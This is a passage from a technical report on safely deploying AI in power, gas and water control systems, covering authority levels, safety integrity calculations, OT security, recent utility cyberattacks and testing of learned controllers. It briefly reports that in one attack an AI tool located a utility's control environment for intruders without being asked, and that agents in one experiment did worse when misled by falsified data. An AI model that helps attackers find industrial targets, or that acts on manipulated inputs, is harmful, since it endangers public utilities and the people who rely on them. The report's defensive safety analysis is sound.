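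The critics are right that the forecast lacks a stated method. Their historical argument is weaker, because utilities have only begun to connect this kind of AI to control equipment. The two sides also agree on more than the headlines suggest, since a misplaced decimal that reaches a live grid is a failure of both management and software. A utility can use the forecast as a reason to examine its configuration changes, but the 2028 date is not a probability it can use in its own calculations.

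### The NERC risk survey

In July 2025, NERC asked the North American power industry to rank 34 security risks. "Targeting of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools and Capabilities" ranked 18th of the 21 risks listed in *CIP Roadmap*, a July 2026 presentation (Buchanan, 2026). Supply-chain compromise, ransomware and insider threats were the top three.

The result is weak evidence about AI errors, because NERC defined the item as an attack that poisons a model's training data, and none of the 34 risks covered mistakes by an AI that had not been attacked. The ranking is also rough, because there were 88 responses, the scores were close together, and 43 responses indicated fatigue with the number of risks. NERC (2026) later dropped about a dozen risks, mostly because they ranked clearly lower, so AI probably ranked nearer the middle of the original list than "18th of 21" implies.

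### Four grades of authority

A utility that decides to use AI can still choose how far the AI's output travels without a person's approval.

| Grade | Example | What speaks for it | Check it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads data only | Predicting generator wear for maintenance planners | The AI has no route to the equipment, and errors usually leave time for inspection | Continued inspections, which engineers compare with the predictions |
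| Advises an operator | Proposing compressor settings on a gas pipeline | The operator may know things that the model does not | A calculation that does not rely on the AI's data, and enough time to do it |
| Changes set-points within fixed limits | Adjusting the coagulant dose | The response is quick and the possible error is small | Limits on the size and speed of changes, which the AI cannot alter |
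| Acts in closed loop | Activating reserve power on a grid | The process needs decisions faster or more often than people can approve them | Separate protection, and a fallback that works without the AI |

The last two grades can be confused because both are forms of closed-loop control. In the third, the AI may move the target only within a narrow band that operators choose. In the fourth, the AI runs the process across its normal operating range.

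CISA and its partners describe a maintenance tool that reads operational technology data but cannot write to the control system. A statistical test flags unusual predictions, and a log records the inputs and outputs. Read-only access suits a utility's first use of AI because staff can learn, at little risk, how often the model is wrong. But staff can give the model more authority without changing its software. If planners begin to cancel inspections whenever it predicts no wear, a fault it misses can go unnoticed until the equipment breaks down.

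Limiting an AI to advising an operator is a safeguard only if the operator has time to check the advice. If a water treatment tool recommends a chemical dose every five minutes and a proper check takes four, the operator would spend 48 minutes of every hour on checks and would probably start to approve recommendations unread. The tool could instead report only dose changes of more than 2 milligrams per litre, which might reduce the checks to a few a day.

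If the process really needs a decision every five minutes, an enforced limit is safer than an approval that has become a formality. People tend to accept automated advice, but a limit in the PLC works regardless of how alert the operator is.

If the AI can change set-points within fixed limits, those limits should cover speed as well as range. Suppose the correct dose is 20 milligrams per litre, but a dirty turbidity meter causes the AI to send a set-point of 35. If the PLC allows a change of only 1 milligram per litre every five minutes, the dose reaches 26 after half an hour. This gives operators back some of the time they had for noticing the fault when they set the dose by hand.

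The same limit also slows a correct response. If a storm requires 30 milligrams per litre, the dose takes 50 minutes to reach that level, longer than a prompt operator might need. CISA and its partners suggest using readings from alternative sensors to decide when a person should intervene. The PLC could, for example, allow steps of 5 milligrams per litre when a second meter agrees with the first, so the dose would reach 30 in ten minutes. If the meters disagree, it could keep the slow limit and call an operator.

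Whether a limit is safe also depends on conditions. A dose that suits cloudy water may be far too high when the river is clear. Engineers need to check the whole permitted range against each season and flow, or narrow the range when conditions change.

**Acting in closed loop.** Supervisors can protect a closed loop only if they can take over before the process reaches a dangerous state. Drawing on ISO standards work, Sharma and Pursiainen argue that more autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and regain control in time. An operator who needs ten minutes to understand a pumping fault can still take over in time if the town's tank holds four hours of water. Ten minutes would have been too long during the Spanish grid collapse in April 2025. When a process moves that quickly, an override button adds little, and the separate protection has to work without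 human help.

A utility can give one AI component different levels of authority for different actions. A waterworks could let its model adjust the chemical dose but require an operator's approval before the model closes the river intake. The utility can also reduce the model's authority in unfamiliar conditions, such as when turbidity exceeds anything in the training data. Operators would then take over when the plant is hardest to run, so they need regular practice at controlling it themselves.

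### Who should have the final say

CISA and its partners warn that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions, mainly because the models can produce false but plausible information. The warning concerns functional safety, so it does not rule out an assistant that searches manuals or drafts maintenance requests.

An AI agent is much harder to verify than a simple pressure switch, which further supports the agencies' position. In Xia's experiment, the Claude agents had no failures on 174 unsafe requests involving falsified readings, but an agent that failed 1.7 per cent of the time would still pass that many independent trials about one time in 20. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real emergencies, and Xia's agents did worse once the data included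 a misleading note. Better models may pass longer tests, but a utility would have to repeat the tests whenever the model changed.

In a 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC also wanted operators to make the final decision. The best argument for this is that operators know things that are missing from the data. For example, a model may treat a power line as available when a crew is about to start work on it. Making decisions regularly also maintains the skills operators need when the AI fails. This argument is strong for switching a line or restarting a network, where a mistake can do great harm and a few minutes' delay usually does little.

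Supporters of faster automation can argue that requiring human approval may also harm customers. A person who approves every action may delay the response without improving the decision, which could let a preventable failure spread. Supporters can cite the lost hour in Ohio and Swissgrid's little-used advisory tool. Their argument is strongest for frequent, familiar decisions with measurable results, such as choosing reserve power.

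Sharma and Pursiainen accept part of both arguments in their case for bounded autonomy. They would allow full automation for routine operation, and for stopping electrical cascades that are too fast for people to stop, provided that the system's design assures functional safety. They would require human approval before service restoration and other decisions with serious consequences. In a crisis, people would set the goals and limits. The scheme is untested, but it treats different actions separately, which is more useful than a single rule for all AI.

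The remaining difficult case is an emergency that is both fast and unfamiliar, like Spain's high-voltage cascade. People cannot respond in time, and a learned model may not have been trained on anything like it. The expert panel recommends automatic switching of shunt reactors, which could use a fixed voltage threshold instead of AI. The switching would respond to the voltage itself, without identifying the kind of emergency.

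## Where IT security practice falls short of physical safety

An AI component runs on servers, software libraries and network links, so a utility's IT security staff usually help protect it. These staff work to keep information confidential, accurate and available. The engineers who run pumps and compressors must also ensure functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems acting correctly. December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners defines safety and security separately. A secure controller can still add too much of a chemical to a town's water. A standard precaution against hackers can also stop the equipment that keeps the water safe.

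### Where the two practices conflict

In IT security, zero trust means assuming that an intruder may already be inside the network and checking every request for access. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State, explains why utilities cannot simply copy this approach from their office networks. The table compares usual IT practice with the agencies' advice for operational technology (OT).

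| Situation | Usual IT practice | Danger in OT | Advice for OT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor releases a security patch | Install it within days | Restarting a controller can interrupt the process | Wait for a planned maintenance window, unless the risk from an attack is unusually large |
| Staff need a list of devices | Send test messages to every address | An old device may stop working | Listen to existing traffic, and scan only where engineers know the equipment well |
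| Someone enters several wrong passwords | Lock the account | An operator may lose control in an emergency | Provide emergency accounts and audit their use |
| An intruder may be on the network | Disconnect the affected machines | Operators may lose sight or control of the process | Agree with operators in advance what to disconnect, and for how long |

If a patch restarted the PLC at the river waterworks and stopped the dosing pump for ten minutes, about 170 cubic metres of water would pass without coagulant. In a planned shutdown, operators can close the intake first and supply the town from its tank. David Sequino, who heads the security company OmniTrust, argues in SC Media's *Unspecified threat actors targeting US water systems, CISA warns* that telling water operators simply to install patches ignores the risk of restarting a controller in the middle of a process. But CISA recommends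 patching remote-access equipment more often, because it protects the way into the control network.

Scanning a network to list its devices can stop old controllers from working, because their makers expected them to exchange only a few kinds of message with a few known machines. Listening to the network's traffic is safer but may miss devices that rarely communicate.

An office worker can usually wait 15 minutes for a locked account to reopen, but the final collapse of the Spanish grid in April 2025 took less time than that. CISA therefore treats emergency access as non-negotiable and suggests "break-glass" accounts, which staff use only in emergencies and which expire after a short time.

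Whether to cut a connection depends on what intruders have reached. If they have compromised the safety network, CISA suggests that shutting down the process may limit the harm to financial losses. If they have reached only a disconnected engineering workstation, the plant may be able to keep running. For cases in between, the agencies warn that aggressive isolation can itself cause a safety incident.

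Security software could block the AI by mistake. During a storm, a water plant's dosing model changes the dose more often and by larger amounts than usual, which may look like an intruder's work. Suppose the software disables the model's account when the dose is 20 milligrams per litre and the river water needs 30. If operators take two hours to notice, the plant underdoses 2,000 cubic metres of water. It would be safer for the software to alert an operator instead, or for the PLC to switch to its programmed dose table whenever the model loses access.

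### Valid commands that are dangerous

Security checks on a command establish who sent it, whether the sender has permission and whether anyone altered it on the way. In the earlier example, a dirty turbidity meter leads the dosing model to request 35 milligrams per litre instead of 20. The command comes from the model's own account, which has permission to change the dose, and its digital signature is intact. The command passes every check because none of them compares the dose with the condition of the river.

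Monitoring for unusual behaviour helps only in part. CISA describes two methods. Baseline-based detection uses statistics to identify departures from normal operation, so it might accept a wrong dose of 35 because the plant uses that much in storms. Specification-based detection, which CISA likens to a simple safety system, compares behaviour with a range that engineers have defined, but a range of 10 to 40 would also allow that dose.

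### Hazard analysis and layers of protection

Safety engineers start from the possible accident and work back to its causes. In a hazard and operability study, a common form of hazard analysis, a team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if each flow, pressure or level were too high, too low, absent or reversed. The team then lists the causes and existing protections. When the plant adds AI, the team can ask the same questions about the model's output, and also what would happen if it arrived late or stopped changing. An attack and an honest mistake can both be causes under the same entry, such as "pressure too high".

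Next, the engineers estimate how often each cause would lead to an accident. A demand is an event that requires a protection to act. A protection counts as an independent layer if it can prevent the accident by itself, does not depend on whatever caused the demand or on another layer, and can be tested. If the layers are independent, the accident rate is the demand rate multiplied by each layer's probability of failure.

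Suppose the pressure at a gas compressor station rises dangerously once every ten years on average. An alarm tells an operator to reduce it, but this fails one time in ten, because either the alarm does not sound or the operator responds too late. If that fails, a safety instrumented system shuts down the compressor, but this fails one time in 100. The expected accident rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years.

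### Safety integrity levels

The shutdown's failure probability determines which safety integrity level (SIL) it can reach. Two International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards use these levels. IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process industries such as gas and chemicals. Protective relays on power grids mostly follow other standards.

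| Level | Probability of failure when a demand occurs | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

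The probabilities in the middle column apply to a safety function that is called on at most once a year. The compressor shutdown, at exactly one in 100, is at the best end of SIL 1. A level describes the whole function, including the pressure sensor, the logic and the valve or switch that carries out the action. A highly reliable controller therefore achieves little if it depends on an unreliable sensor.

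The failure probability also depends on how often engineers test the shutdown. Suppose it develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average and is tested every year. A fault lasts about six months before a test reveals it, so the shutdown is out of order about 1 per cent of the time. Testing every two years would double that to 2 per cent and double the accident rate.

To claim a SIL, the standards require disciplined design, review and testing as well as meeting the failure range. These practices are meant to prevent mistakes that every copy of a program would share. They are hard to apply to a learned model because a reviewer cannot check its rules line by line.

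### What an AI optimiser does to the layers

Now suppose the pipeline company installs an AI optimiser that chooses pressure set-points to save fuel. The optimiser runs the station closer to the pressure limit, so dangerous demands rise from 0.1 to 0.5 a year. The company also replaces the old alarm with one that the optimiser generates.

The company cannot count the new alarm as a layer of protection when the optimiser causes the problem, because a wrong estimate that leads the optimiser to raise the pressure too far may also keep the alarm silent. The alarm might still work in some cases, but the calculation leaves it out, so the accident rate becomes 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year, or once in 200 years.

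| | Before AI | AI optimiser also generates alarm | AI optimiser with separate alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous demands a year | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that the alarm layer fails | 0.1 | 1 (no credit) | 0.1 |
| Probability that the shutdown fails | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Accidents a year | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Average interval | 10,000 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |

Accidents become fifty times as frequent, even though the safety instrumented system has not changed and there has been no attack. More frequent demands account for a factor of five, and the loss of the independent alarm accounts for a factor of ten. Keeping the old alarm would therefore remove most of the increase at little cost.

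To return to one accident in 10,000 years without a separate alarm, the company would need a shutdown that fails no more than once in 5,000 demands (SIL 3). With the separate alarm, one failure in 500 demands would be enough (SIL 2). The company could also keep the optimiser further from the pressure limit and give up some of the fuel saving.

Sharing a sensor would be worse than sharing the alarm. Suppose one dangerous demand in ten occurs because a pressure sensor reads too low, and both the optimiser and the shutdown use that sensor. The shutdown cannot respond to these demands, so all 0.05 a year lead to accidents. The other 0.45 demands a year add 0.0045 accidents, for a total of about 0.055 a year, or one every 18 years.

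Under IEC 61511, analysts must assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless its maker built it to the safety standard. They also may not credit a protection in such a system with reducing risk more than tenfold. A vendor therefore cannot use an optimistic estimate, such as one dangerous demand per century from its optimiser, to replace a separate safety system.

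A good optimiser could also make demands less frequent, for example by predicting a pressure rise and slowing the compressor early. If it halved the original demand rate and the company kept the separate alarm, the accident rate would fall to 0.00005 a year. The company would need operating records to support that estimate, but at 0.05 demands a year it would see only one every 20 years on average. Near misses, such as the pressure coming within 2 bar of the limit, would provide evidence sooner.

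### Standards for AI in safety systems

IEC is revising IEC 61508, whose second edition dates from 2010. By 9 May 2025, standards bodies had finished reviewing IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of part 1 of the third edition. According to IEC, the revision clarifies how the standard applies to AI, human factors and security.

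The draft sorts AI into "software technology classes", an idea explained in ISO and IEC's technical report TR 5469 (2024). Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is sufficient for class III. According to the text from BSI, the British standards body, the draft covers class I directly and class II only in combination with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440.

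TS 22440 was still in development in 2026. Part 3, which gives examples, was only a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April. Work on IEC 61508 was further along. IEC had the final text of part 2, which covers hardware and complete systems, by 29 May. The text adds requirements on common-cause failures, and voting on it closed on 13 November, according to IEC.

Until TS 22440 is complete, a utility that wants to put a class II model inside a safety function has no finished international method for justifying it. It can more easily keep the AI outside that function and protect the process with a conventional safety system. Both TR 5469 and the planned scope of part 2 of TS 22440 include this arrangement. The compressor company could use its optimiser this way today, but it would still have to include the extra demands in its hazard analysis.

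### Attacks on utilities

Security staff would notice that the compressor calculation wrongly assumes failures are accidental and independent. An attacker can disable the alarm and the shutdown together, then cause the dangerous demand. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) describes a CISA advisory on attackers who disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic without operators being notified. If that happened at the compressor station, every demand would cause an accident, and the once-in-10,000-years estimate would no longer apply.

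*Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber-response team, describes cyberattacks in Poland on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures. The attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a power station that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the local grid operators but kept generating. At the power station, security software blocked an attempt to destroy data. CERT Polska found that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

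The full damage became public only in August 2026. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed an attack on a smaller heat and power plant that serves 50,000 residents. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water. Operators responded quickly, so the outage was short and residents did not lose heat.

Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* reports that the intruders behind the failed AI-assisted attempt on the control systems of the water utility near Monterrey, described earlier, also compromised 11 Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. The AI identified the utility's operational technology (OT) environment without being asked to look for one. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure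 Risk* notes that Dragos saw no new ability to attack industrial equipment. The case is therefore better evidence that AI can help intruders find industrial targets than that it can help them cause damage.

Attackers had more effect on water systems in the United States. In April 2026, EPA (2026) and other agencies warned that Iranian-affiliated attackers were disrupting OT at some drinking-water and wastewater systems. On 26 and 27 July, attackers struck more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. They shut down Braham's well and treatment plant, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. Most of the affected utilities kept operating by hand, and officials in the communities named said the water remained safe. Nine systems in Michigan also reported attacks.

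The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) records incidents in at least seven states, with effects that included flooding and loss of pressure. CISA also reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. It counted more than 100 exposed water-sector systems that attackers targeted in July, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. The FBI noted that outside contractors had set up similar networks for several victims, which may have let attackers repeat their success. Similar networks can share a weakness that attackers look for, which is another case of the common-cause problem.

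The agencies did not say who was behind the July attacks, though two groups with links to Iran claimed the one in Minnesota. In Britain, hackers reportedly caused a power plant to shut down for four days, without affecting the wider electricity supply. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* attributes that account to The Telegraph and notes that the type of plant was unknown. In November, the US Homeland Security Secretary said Iranian attacks had historically caused minor, local damage but warned that poorly protected infrastructure could suffer far worse, according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026).

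None of these attacks caused a cascading failure, but they showed that attackers can stop turbines and treatment plants. Utilities therefore need to secure their plants as well as their offices. Safety measures limited some of the harm, but so did ordinary security software at the large Polish power station.

### Why slow patching now costs more

AI also weakens the case for waiting until a planned shutdown to install a patch. It helps researchers find more software flaws, including some that went unnoticed for years. Once a vendor releases a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Experts told Axios that AI reduces the time, money and expertise attackers need to exploit weaknesses in specialised equipment.

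Suppose researchers find four serious flaws a year in a PLC's software, and the utility installs patches once a year. Each flaw stays unpatched for six months on average, so the PLC typically has two unpatched flaws. If AI triples the rate of discovery, the PLC typically has six.

The problem gets worse if attackers work faster. If they need 90 days to turn a published flaw into a working attack, the PLC is exposed to each flaw for an average of about 104 days before the annual shutdown. If AI reduces the 90 days to three, the average exposure rises to about 180 days. If there are also three times as many flaws, total exposure is about five times the original level. Patching every three months would cut the average exposure per flaw to about 43 days, but the utility would have to interrupt the process four times a year instead of once.

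CISA recommends using decision trees to weigh downtime against the risk of an attack. If a patch has to wait, the utility can isolate the vulnerable device, restrict its connections or filter harmful traffic before it arrives. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which set patch deadlines for the bulk power system, also let utilities adopt a plan to reduce the risk instead of installing a patch promptly. Where two controllers can each run the process, engineers can patch one while the other works.

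Some old controllers no longer receive patches, and patching does little to protect a controller that is exposed to the internet with a weak password. The FBI and EPA therefore make disconnecting such equipment from the internet the first priority. But Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos told SC Media that finding and securing every exposed device can take days or weeks, while the Minnesota attacks suggest that defenders may have only hours.

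### Zero trust adapted to control systems

CISA and its partner agencies keep the central idea of zero trust, that being on the network does not entitle anyone to access, but change how utilities apply it. Many old controllers cannot check a user's identity, so the agencies recommend a separate, well-protected computer, called a jump host, as the only entry point for remote users. The jump host can require a second proof of identity even if the controller behind it cannot. The agencies also advise against linking staff's office accounts to their control system accounts, because a stolen office password could then give access to both.

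Many control systems send messages that anyone on the network can read. Encrypting them would protect their contents but might add delay, and an expired certificate could stop communication. CISA generally gives priority to digital signatures, which show who sent a message and whether anyone changed it. A signed message can remain readable, so an expired certificate need not halt the process. The agencies do call for encryption of traffic that crosses outside networks, such as a vendor's remote connection.

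CISA's advice on dividing networks is the most useful for AI. It recommends separating control systems from safety systems, and designing each part of the network to keep working without the others. It also suggests setting permissions for individual data points in a PLC. At the compressor station, the AI optimiser could be allowed to read the pressure and change its set-point, but not to change the alarm threshold or send anything to the shutdown system. An intruder who took over the optimiser would face the same restrictions.

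These permissions protect the independence that the safety calculation depends on, but they do not make the set-point safe. The PLC still needs a fixed pressure limit, and the shutdown needs its own sensor. Many PLCs also have a physical key switch that blocks changes to their program while they run, and the FBI and EPA recommend using it. Staff should check the program before turning the key, because the switch would also lock in a wrong limit or an attacker's change.

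## Testing an AI component before it is connected

After choosing a use for AI, a utility must test whether the component works. CISA and its partners advise owners to start on test equipment, where early trials can be rough and quick, and then move to realistic systems outside production. The AI should enter the live plant only after enough testing on those systems, and testing should continue there. The table divides this process into five stages.

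| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Result that should stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of historical data | Errors in forecasts, doses or alarms, compared with the existing method | How the plant would have responded to the AI's choices | The AI does no better than the existing method on the hardest days |
| Simulation | Effects of the AI's actions, including during faults the site has never had | Anything the simulator leaves out | The AI breaks safety limits more often than the existing control |
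| Real controllers wired to a simulated process | Late commands, incompatible data formats, limits that do not hold | Dirty sensors, worn pumps, the habits of staff | A command gets past a limit, or the fallback does not start when the AI goes silent |
| Running beside the live system without acting | Bad or missing live data, conditions absent from the records | Effects of the AI's own actions, and how staff behave once they rely on it | The AI would have broken a limit, or engineers cannot explain a large disagreement with operators |
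| Limited authority at one site | How the plant and its staff respond to the AI | Rare emergencies, and faults that many sites share | A protection has to stop the AI, or operators cannot regain control in time |

Stopping need not be final. The utility can correct the fault and start again from the first stage.

Replaying past records through the model takes little effort but is easy to do badly. If engineers pick test readings at random from the same year as the training data, the model may be tested on a reading from 10:05 after training on those from 10:00 and 10:10, which makes the test too easy. Testing on a later year is fairer. Even then, the records show only the results of the operators' choices. If an operator dosed 20 milligrams per litre and the model would have chosen 16, the records don't show how clear the water would have been at 16. A simulator can estimate that and pass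 the result back to the model as its next input.

In the third stage, engineers connect the type of PLC used at the plant to a computer that imitates the sensors and pumps. They can then disconnect the AI, delay its commands by 30 seconds or request a dose of 35 milligrams per litre without affecting the water supply. CISA and its partners note that virtual controllers speed up this work when the test does not need physical effects. However, a virtual PLC may not reproduce the timing of the real one.

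The utility should run the AI component beside the live system until the trial has covered the conditions it needs to test, even if that takes a long time, rather than for a fixed period. A trial of a dosing model during a dry summer, for example, would include no storms.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a dosing model is wrong by 0.2 milligrams per litre on 350 calm days and by 6 on 15 storm days. The automated dose table is wrong by 0.6 on calm days and by 2 on storm days. Over the year, the model's average error is 0.44 and the table's is 0.66, but the model's error is three times as large as the table's on storm days, when a wrong dose does most harm. Testers should therefore report errors on difficult days separately.

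The problem gets worse when software uses a model's predictions to choose how to run the plant. *Optimal Control of Dynamic Gas Networks Using Gaussian Processes with Chance-Constraint Reformulation* (Adebiyi, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of a gas network with eight nodes and three compressors. A learned model predicted how far the lowest pressure in the network would stay above the permitted minimum. An optimiser then looked for the compressor settings that used the least energy, while allowing a 1 per cent risk that the pressure would fall below the minimum.

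On 4,490 test cases, the model explained 99.1 per cent of the variation in the pressure margin. But when the optimiser used it to plan 500 new days, pressure fell below the minimum on 71 per cent of them. Settings at which the model overestimates the pressure look cheap and safe, so an optimiser tends to pick them, but randomly chosen test cases seldom include them.

The researchers then checked the optimiser's choices against the full physical equations and added the results to the model's data. After four rounds, the same 500 days had no violations, though the researchers had chosen the fourth round partly because it did well on those days. For compressor schedules that changed every hour, violations were still at 2.3 per cent after twelve rounds. A further correction brought them to 1.03 per cent on 1,000 new days, close to the intended risk.

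How the researchers updated the model also mattered. On the same data, violations occurred on 0.2 per cent of days when they added the new results but kept the model's fitted settings, and on 20.2 per cent of days when they refitted the whole model. A good test result for one version of a model is therefore weak evidence about the next version.

### How many clean trials are enough

A component that passes every trial may still fail in service. By the rule of three, if it has no failures in *n* independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence.

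The rule follows from the probability of *n* successes in a row, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the true failure rate is *p*, and close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That probability drops to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3, so a component that fails once in 1,000 demands would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only one time in 20. Adebiyi and colleagues' result fits the rule, since no violations in 500 days puts the rate below 3/500, or 0.6 per cent.

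Failures during the test raise the number of trials that the utility needs:

| Failures in *n* trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Trials needed to show less than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 |

The utility should decide in advance how many trials to run and how many failures to allow, because even a good component can fail by chance. One that fails on average once in 10,000 demands has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. If engineers correct the model after a failure, the count starts again, because the earlier successes came from a different version.

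The trials must also be independent. A waterworks controller that acts every five minutes makes 3,000 decisions in about ten days. If it rained once in that time, those decisions amount to one trial of how the controller handles a storm.

Finally, the trials have to resemble real demands. The gas compressor station described earlier had one dangerous rise in pressure every two years after the optimiser was installed, so it would take 6,000 years to supply 3,000 real ones. Nearly all the evidence for such a low failure rate must therefore come from simulation, and that evidence is only as reliable as the simulator. A utility that cannot get such evidence can still use the AI where a separate protection makes a higher failure rate tolerable. For example, showing a rate below one in 100 takes only 300 trials without a failure.

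### Testing for spread

The tests so far measure the component's own errors. To find out whether an error could spread, engineers need to put it into a model of the wider network:

1. Collect the component's worst outputs from the earlier stages, including the largest errors in each direction, frozen values and late commands.
2. Apply each one to the network model with all equipment in service.
3. Repeat with one line, pump or compressor already out of service, taking each in turn.
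4. Disconnect whatever becomes overloaded, recalculate the flows and continue until nothing more fails.
5. Repeat with the same error at every site that shares the model.

Suppose an AI schedules car charging in the city with three power lines. At worst, it switches on 30 MW too much charging at the evening peak, raising demand from 780 to 810 MW. With all three lines in service, each carries 270 MW, far below its 400 MW limit. With one line out, the other two would carry 405 MW each and trip, and the city would lose all 810 MW. Engineers can also use the test to set a limit on the AI. If it can never add more than 20 MW, demand stays within the 800 MW that two lines can safely carry.

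A similar test works for the town with the half-full water tank. If an AI postpones pumping for three hours to wait for cheaper power, the tank falls from 2,000 to 500 cubic metres, the reserve for fires, before the main pumps refill it. If only the spare pump is available then, the tank keeps losing 200 cubic metres an hour and is empty two and a half hours later. On a gas pipeline, engineers would remove a compressor and check how long the linepack lasts.

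*Adaptive Line Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026) gives an example of the fourth step. It simulates 500 cascades, each starting with two random failures, and recalculates the state of the grid after every further loss. It trains a controller on 400 of them and tests it on the other 100, comparing it with no control, random switching and a standard rule for choosing lines. This is a sound design for testing a controller meant to stop cascades, but a utility would also need to simulate cascades that begin with the controller's own mistakes, which random failures do not cover.

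The number of test cases grows quickly with the size of the grid. A grid with 46 lines and transformers has 1,035 possible pairs of outages, and combining each pair with 20 bad outputs from the AI component makes 20,700 simulations. Large grids have far more possible simulations, so testers have to choose which to run.

Language-model agents are not yet good at choosing which pairs to check. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on finding the 20 worst pairs on a grid of that size when they could check only 80 pairs in full. A simple rule that began with the most heavily loaded lines found 52 per cent of the worst pairs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 30 per cent, and random choice found 8 per cent. GPT-5.5's results varied widely across the eight versions of the grid. Another model, Command-R, found some severe pairs but usually failed to submit a report.

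Mylonas and colleagues use the term "false-safe" for an unsupported conclusion that a dangerous case is secure. A missed pair can lead to that conclusion, because an engineer may assume that a pair absent from the report is safe. The agents could also have changed the output of power stations to reduce the danger, but none tried. The trial covered only overloads and lost connections, not voltage, so even a perfect score would not show how the agents would handle a cascade like Spain's.

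### Competitions and testbeds

Researchers have compared learned grid controllers in public since 2019, when the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions began. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) reports that they took place every year until 2023. Each entry controls a simulated grid, mainly by switching lines and changing connections inside substations, to prevent a collapse. The simulator, Grid2Op, comes from the French transmission operator RTE.

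The first competition used a grid with 14 substations. According to *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025), a 2020 edition added an opponent that disconnected heavily loaded lines at random, and the 2022 grid had 118 substations and more than 70,000 possible switching actions. The 2022 winner used tree search, which simulates several sequences of actions before choosing one. Programs based on written rules also reached the top three several times, so they remain a serious baseline.

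Water researchers have had a physical testbed since 2015. Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, is a small working plant with six treatment stages. Its best-known data set covers seven days of normal operation and four days with staged attacks, and researchers have used it widely to test anomaly detection software. Real pumps and valves make the testbed more convincing than a simulation. But a detector trained on one week of normal operation has no data on seasonal changes, and might flag the first spring flood as an attack.

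### Results for learned grid controllers

Learned controllers now do very well by some measures on the 14-substation grid. Zetto and colleagues tested a tree-search controller on four-week periods against a good controller of the more common kind, which reacts to the present state without looking ahead.

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) trains a neural network on the same type of grid and then derives a decision tree from the network's choices. The tree has only 100 endpoints, so an engineer can read it. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) tests standard learning methods on grids of several sizes.

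| Test | Controller | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zetto and colleagues, 14 substations | Doing nothing | 10.5% of the period survived on average |
| | Best controller without look-ahead | 91.8% |
| | Tree search | 98.4% |
| Dmitruka and Freivalds, 14 substations | Doing nothing | 3 of 100 three-week tests completed |
| | Neural network | 37 of 100 |
| | Decision tree | 59 of 100 |
| Marchesini and colleagues, 14 substations | Best standard method | 99% of a month survived on average |
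| Marchesini and colleagues, 36 and 118 substations | Best standard method | 29% |

Average survival time can hide many collapses. The decision tree kept the grid running for an average of 78 per cent of the three weeks, yet the grid collapsed in 41 of the 100 tests. In one scenario, every controller failed at about the same time. In another, the decision tree kept the grid running for all three weeks but briefly loaded a line to more than 120 per cent of its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, but a real line might have sagged into nearby vegetation.

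Marchesini and colleagues found that success on a small grid did not lead to success on larger ones. A vendor's result on 14 substations is therefore poor evidence of performance on a real network, which may have thousands of connection points. The low scores on larger grids do not show that such grids are too difficult, because the team limited each run to 48 hours of computing and a specialised program had won the 2022 competition on 118 substations.

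A written rule helped more than explicit safety training. The rule made the best method leave the grid alone while every line was below 95 per cent of its limit, and this raised the method's survival on the small grid from 74 to 99 per cent. A controller trained instead with penalties for overloads and lost supply did worse and still broke the limits often.

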